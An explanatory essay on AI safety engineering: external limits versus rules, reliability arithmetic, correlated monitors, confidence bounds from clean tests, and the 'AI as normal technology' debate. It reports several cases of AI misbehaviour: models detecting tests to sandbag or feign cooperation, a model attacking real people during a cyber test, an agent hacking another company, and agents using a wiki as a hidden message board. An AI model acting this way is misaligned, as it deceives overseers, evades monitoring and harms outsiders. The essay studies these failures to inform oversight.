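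Suppose an AI runs the bakery chain. The owners can't specify which shops it should open, but they can rule out emptying the company's bank account. To help prevent that, they ask the bank to require a second signature on payments above $10,000. The bank applies this limit whatever the AI is trying to do. But the AI could still make a hundred payments of $9,999, so the owners also need a daily limit on total payments. They may not think of every such gap.

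Byrnes responds to a related proposal to require the AI to obey the law. If developers train a smart AI to follow the letter of a list of prohibitions, he expects it to find loopholes however long the list is. If they can get it to follow the spirit, they could replace the list with "Don't do bad things." He thinks nobody knows how to do either reliably.

This argument works better against rules the AI has to follow than against limits somebody else enforces. One commenter proposes a switch, isolated from any network, that cuts the power to a data centre. Engineers can understand the switch completely even if they don't understand the AI. But someone would have to recognise in time that it was needed, and a company that relied on the AI for everything would be reluctant to use it.

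### Narrow tasks and unreliable parts

One commenter argues that AI engineers could also aim lower and concentrate on getting narrow tasks right 99.99% of the time, just as car makers don't solve every problem that cars cause for society. Byrnes replies that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and fail completely at high speed in cold rain. He calls a system robust only if it keeps working when conditions change. He thinks language models are much less robust than they are reliable, since users can trick every model built so far into breaking its rules.

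Small error rates also add up. An agent that gets each step right 99.99% of the time will make a mistake in almost one in ten jobs of 1,000 steps (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). A commenter who has worked on large cloud systems says that beyond about 99.9%, each further improvement costs far more than the last. It also means fewer features and slower changes, which a company racing its competitors will not want to accept.

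This approach works best for narrow tasks where the limits don't remove most of the AI's value. An AI that writes mathematical proofs could be better than any human mathematician and still affect little outside its computer until somebody uses a proof, whereas an AI that runs a company has to deal with suppliers, staff and customers.

A third suggestion is to build a reliable system from unreliable parts. A data centre may run thousands of copies of a model, so it might not matter if a few misbehave as long as others catch them. Suppose three AI monitors check an agent's actions and each misses 5% of the harmful ones. If their mistakes are independent, only one harmful action in 8,000 will get past all three (0.05³ = 0.000125). But if the monitors are copies of the same model, they may all miss some actions for the same reason. If that happens with one harmful action in 100, at least 80 times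 as many will get past all three as when their mistakes are independent.

Engineers can reduce this problem by using different models as monitors or by adding simple controls such as the bank's payment limit. They would still need to test whether the monitors' mistakes are independent.

### How much a clean test proves

A factory's control chart shows whether a known defect rate has changed, but an AI developer who tests for dangerous behaviour may see no failures at all. Suppose a model gets through 3,000 independent tests without one. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% confidence limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

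(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

If a developer runs 3,000 tests and sees no failures, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, which is 3 divided by the number of tests. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, so the same calculation works for any large number of tests without a failure.

A failure rate of 0.1% may be good enough for a tool that drafts memos, but a model that handled a million tasks a day at that rate would fail about 1,000 times a day. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure. The tests would also have to be different enough to count as independent, since 3,000 variations on the same 30 situations provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate situations.

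### When a model suspects a test

An AI model may behave differently if it detects a test, whereas a loaf of bread weighs the same whether or not an inspector is watching. Researchers call the ability to detect a test evaluation awareness. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model with this ability may mislead researchers by deliberately doing badly on a test for a dangerous skill, or by appearing more cooperative than it is.

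Even very simple systems can evolve to behave differently when they are tested. Korzekwa recounts an experiment with simulated organisms, small programs that copied themselves and mutated. The researcher, Charles Ofria, wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so after each mutation he measured the organism's speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it had become faster. This worked for a while, but then the speeds rose anyway. The organisms had evolved to recognise the inputs in the test environment and stop copying themselves there. They had no plan to deceive anyone. The fast organisms that survived were those that happened to slow down during the test.

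Language models can reason explicitly about the tests they are given. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, described models that looked for the grading script during a test and worked out what the grader would reward. Covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed the models' awareness of being tested, and less common when they added it. This suggests that a model can look safer in a test it recognises than it is in real use.

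This awareness seems to be growing. Hobbhahn put it at 1–2% for Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models, and later models could be far more suspicious.

Suppose the model with 3,000 clean results suspected it was being tested in 96% of them, and that those 2,880 results are no evidence of how it behaves in real use. That would leave only 120 results, and the limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.1% to 2.5% (3 / 120). At a million tasks a day, the limit would allow up to 25,000 failures a day instead of 1,000.

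This is a worst-case assumption, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is, and may behave no differently even if it does. If the model also suspected a test in 96% of its ordinary work, the tests would match that work in this respect and there would be no reason to discard them, so developers should measure suspicion in real use as well. Even the 2.5% limit assumes that the 120 remaining tests are typical, which they won't be if the model failed to suspect them only because they were easy.

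A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave well. In July 2026, during a cyber-security test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks it is in a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret when a model thinks this.

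### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers already rely on such tests when they argue that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, based its case about misalignment on several linked claims. It argued that Anthropic's models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent known misalignment from causing a catastrophe. One limitation it listed was that models might notice tests more often than Anthropic believes.

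The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They also questioned the report's methodology, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but did not redact anything.

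An aircraft passes its tests because engineers have evidence that it will fly safely. METR's assessment of Anthropic's models rests more on evidence that they could not yet do catastrophic harm, which becomes outdated as models improve. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated in November that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A developer that relies on its models being too weak to cause a disaster needs accurate measurements of those capabilities.

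Better auditors alone would not solve this. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks the enthusiasm for outside audits exceeds what the science supports. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and it is hard to tell whether a model that does well on an alignment benchmark simply learned in training to game it. Outsiders also have trouble checking the auditors' reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

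### Harm before release

Korzekwa argued in 2023 that even a perfect test just before release could come too late. A faulty brake line is little danger to the public until the car is on the road, so it makes sense to inspect the car before selling it. Product-safety rules work by keeping a product from affecting the world until it has passed. But advanced AI might seek influence nobody gave it, by exploiting a flaw in its test environment or manipulating the people who run the test. Korzekwa thought this might not take great ability, since computer viruses have been spreading by themselves for decades.

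His argument was mostly theoretical at the time, but in July 2026 an OpenAI agent under test hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded in August by slowing development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems. The British institute's incident happened the same month. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it caused no real-world harm, but the institute still considered it serious.

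These cases show that a safety check has to begin before release, but product-style rules may still be useful. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) favours assessing a whole company at regular intervals over assessing one model when it goes on sale. That would resemble the FAA's approval of an aircraft maker's production system more than its inspection of a finished aeroplane.

### The case for treating AI as normal technology

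Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would expect tests of a model to be inadequate, and they don't think safety should depend on them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe a sepsis-prediction tool from the software company Epic that seemed highly accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so it could do misleadingly well in a test without detecting that it was being tested.

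Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that organisations should, and mostly will, adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Suppose somebody tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owner will switch it off and its maker will have to redesign it, long before anyone lets it run a factory. An AI has to perform reliably in less important jobs before people trust it with more important ones. Companies have a commercial reason to insist on this, and regulators can require it where companies don't. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and did well, while Uber and Cruise had worse safety records and left the business.

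Gradual adoption also helps with the sampling problem. A customer-service agent might handle three million ordinary requests in a few months, as many as a developer would need to support a failure rate below one in a million. If the agent sometimes treats a real request as a test, its response is still part of how it behaves in actual use. The requests count as evidence only if someone notices the failures, but a wrong refund is usually easier to notice and correct than a catastrophe.

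Narayanan and Kapoor also want most of the protection to be outside the model. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so email filters and secure browsers are a better defence than a model that refuses. For AI agents, they recommend established methods such as giving a system only the access it needs, making its actions reversible, and stopping it automatically when it crosses a limit. These are close to the limits that Leveson's approach suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI as an important engineering problem, and they expect better AI to help detect it.

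Narayanan and Kapoor class AI as a normal technology, along with electricity and the internet. They think its capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change how they work. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity for decades, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust test scores as a guide to progress, because the tasks that are easiest to measure tend to be the least like professional work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam tests knowledge of the law more than the practical skills lawyers need. To guard against catastrophic risks, they recommend resilience, meaning steps taken now that help society deal with surprises later.

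AI would still need safety specialists if it were a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI safety research has produced "a great abundance of ideas" for preventing accidents. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero, and somebody has to do that research. They compare the risk to an asteroid that seemed in early 2025 to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until astronomers measured it further.

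### The facts in dispute

Byrnes and Korzekwa share many of these conclusions about current products. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about what more capable systems will do and what companies will do with them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's gradual approach assumes that good behaviour in small jobs predicts good behaviour in large ones. Byrnes questions this, comparing the approach to testing whether a nuclear bomb will ignite the atmosphere by first exploding one a tenth of the size, then one a fifth of the size. If the danger appears only above a certain size, each success is little evidence that the next step will be safe. An AI that handles refunds honestly has never had the chance to seize control of anything important. Researchers could look for early signs of such behaviour by giving models gradually more power in realistic simulations, although the models might detect that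 they are being tested.

The two sides also disagree about how soon people will give AI that power. Byrnes sees a "quadrillion-dollar" incentive to build AI that can run companies for years without human help. Narayanan and Kapoor think poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth using that way. Their prediction fits hospitals and banks, which are regulated and slow to purchase, better than it fits AI developers. A developer can use its newest model for research before anyone outside the company has tested it. Mowshowitz reports that METR attributes most of the recent acceleration in AI progress to AI's contribution to research, so the companies with the most capable models may also be the quickest to rely on them.

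It is also uncertain whether early failures will be small enough to learn from. The incidents of July 2026 support Narayanan and Kapoor in one respect, because OpenAI slowed down and the British institute improved its security before anything worse happened. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, objects to calling such agents "rogue" because the word treats software as a person and hides other important issues. But he also says that OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and that the company apparently knew for many months without disclosing it. Other companies can't learn from a near miss they haven't heard about, and Byrnes expects that some failures would leave nobody a second attempt.

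Finally, they disagree about whether people's ability to control AI will keep up with AI. Boaz Barak's comparison with aviation suggests that it may not, if safety improves over decades and capabilities over months. Narayanan and Kapoor expect better AI to strengthen the defence as well. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December report from the British institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than expected. Their data cover only part of one year, and developers might be able to reverse the trend by training models differently. Still, the evidence so far is a reason not to rely on monitoring to improve as fast as the models.
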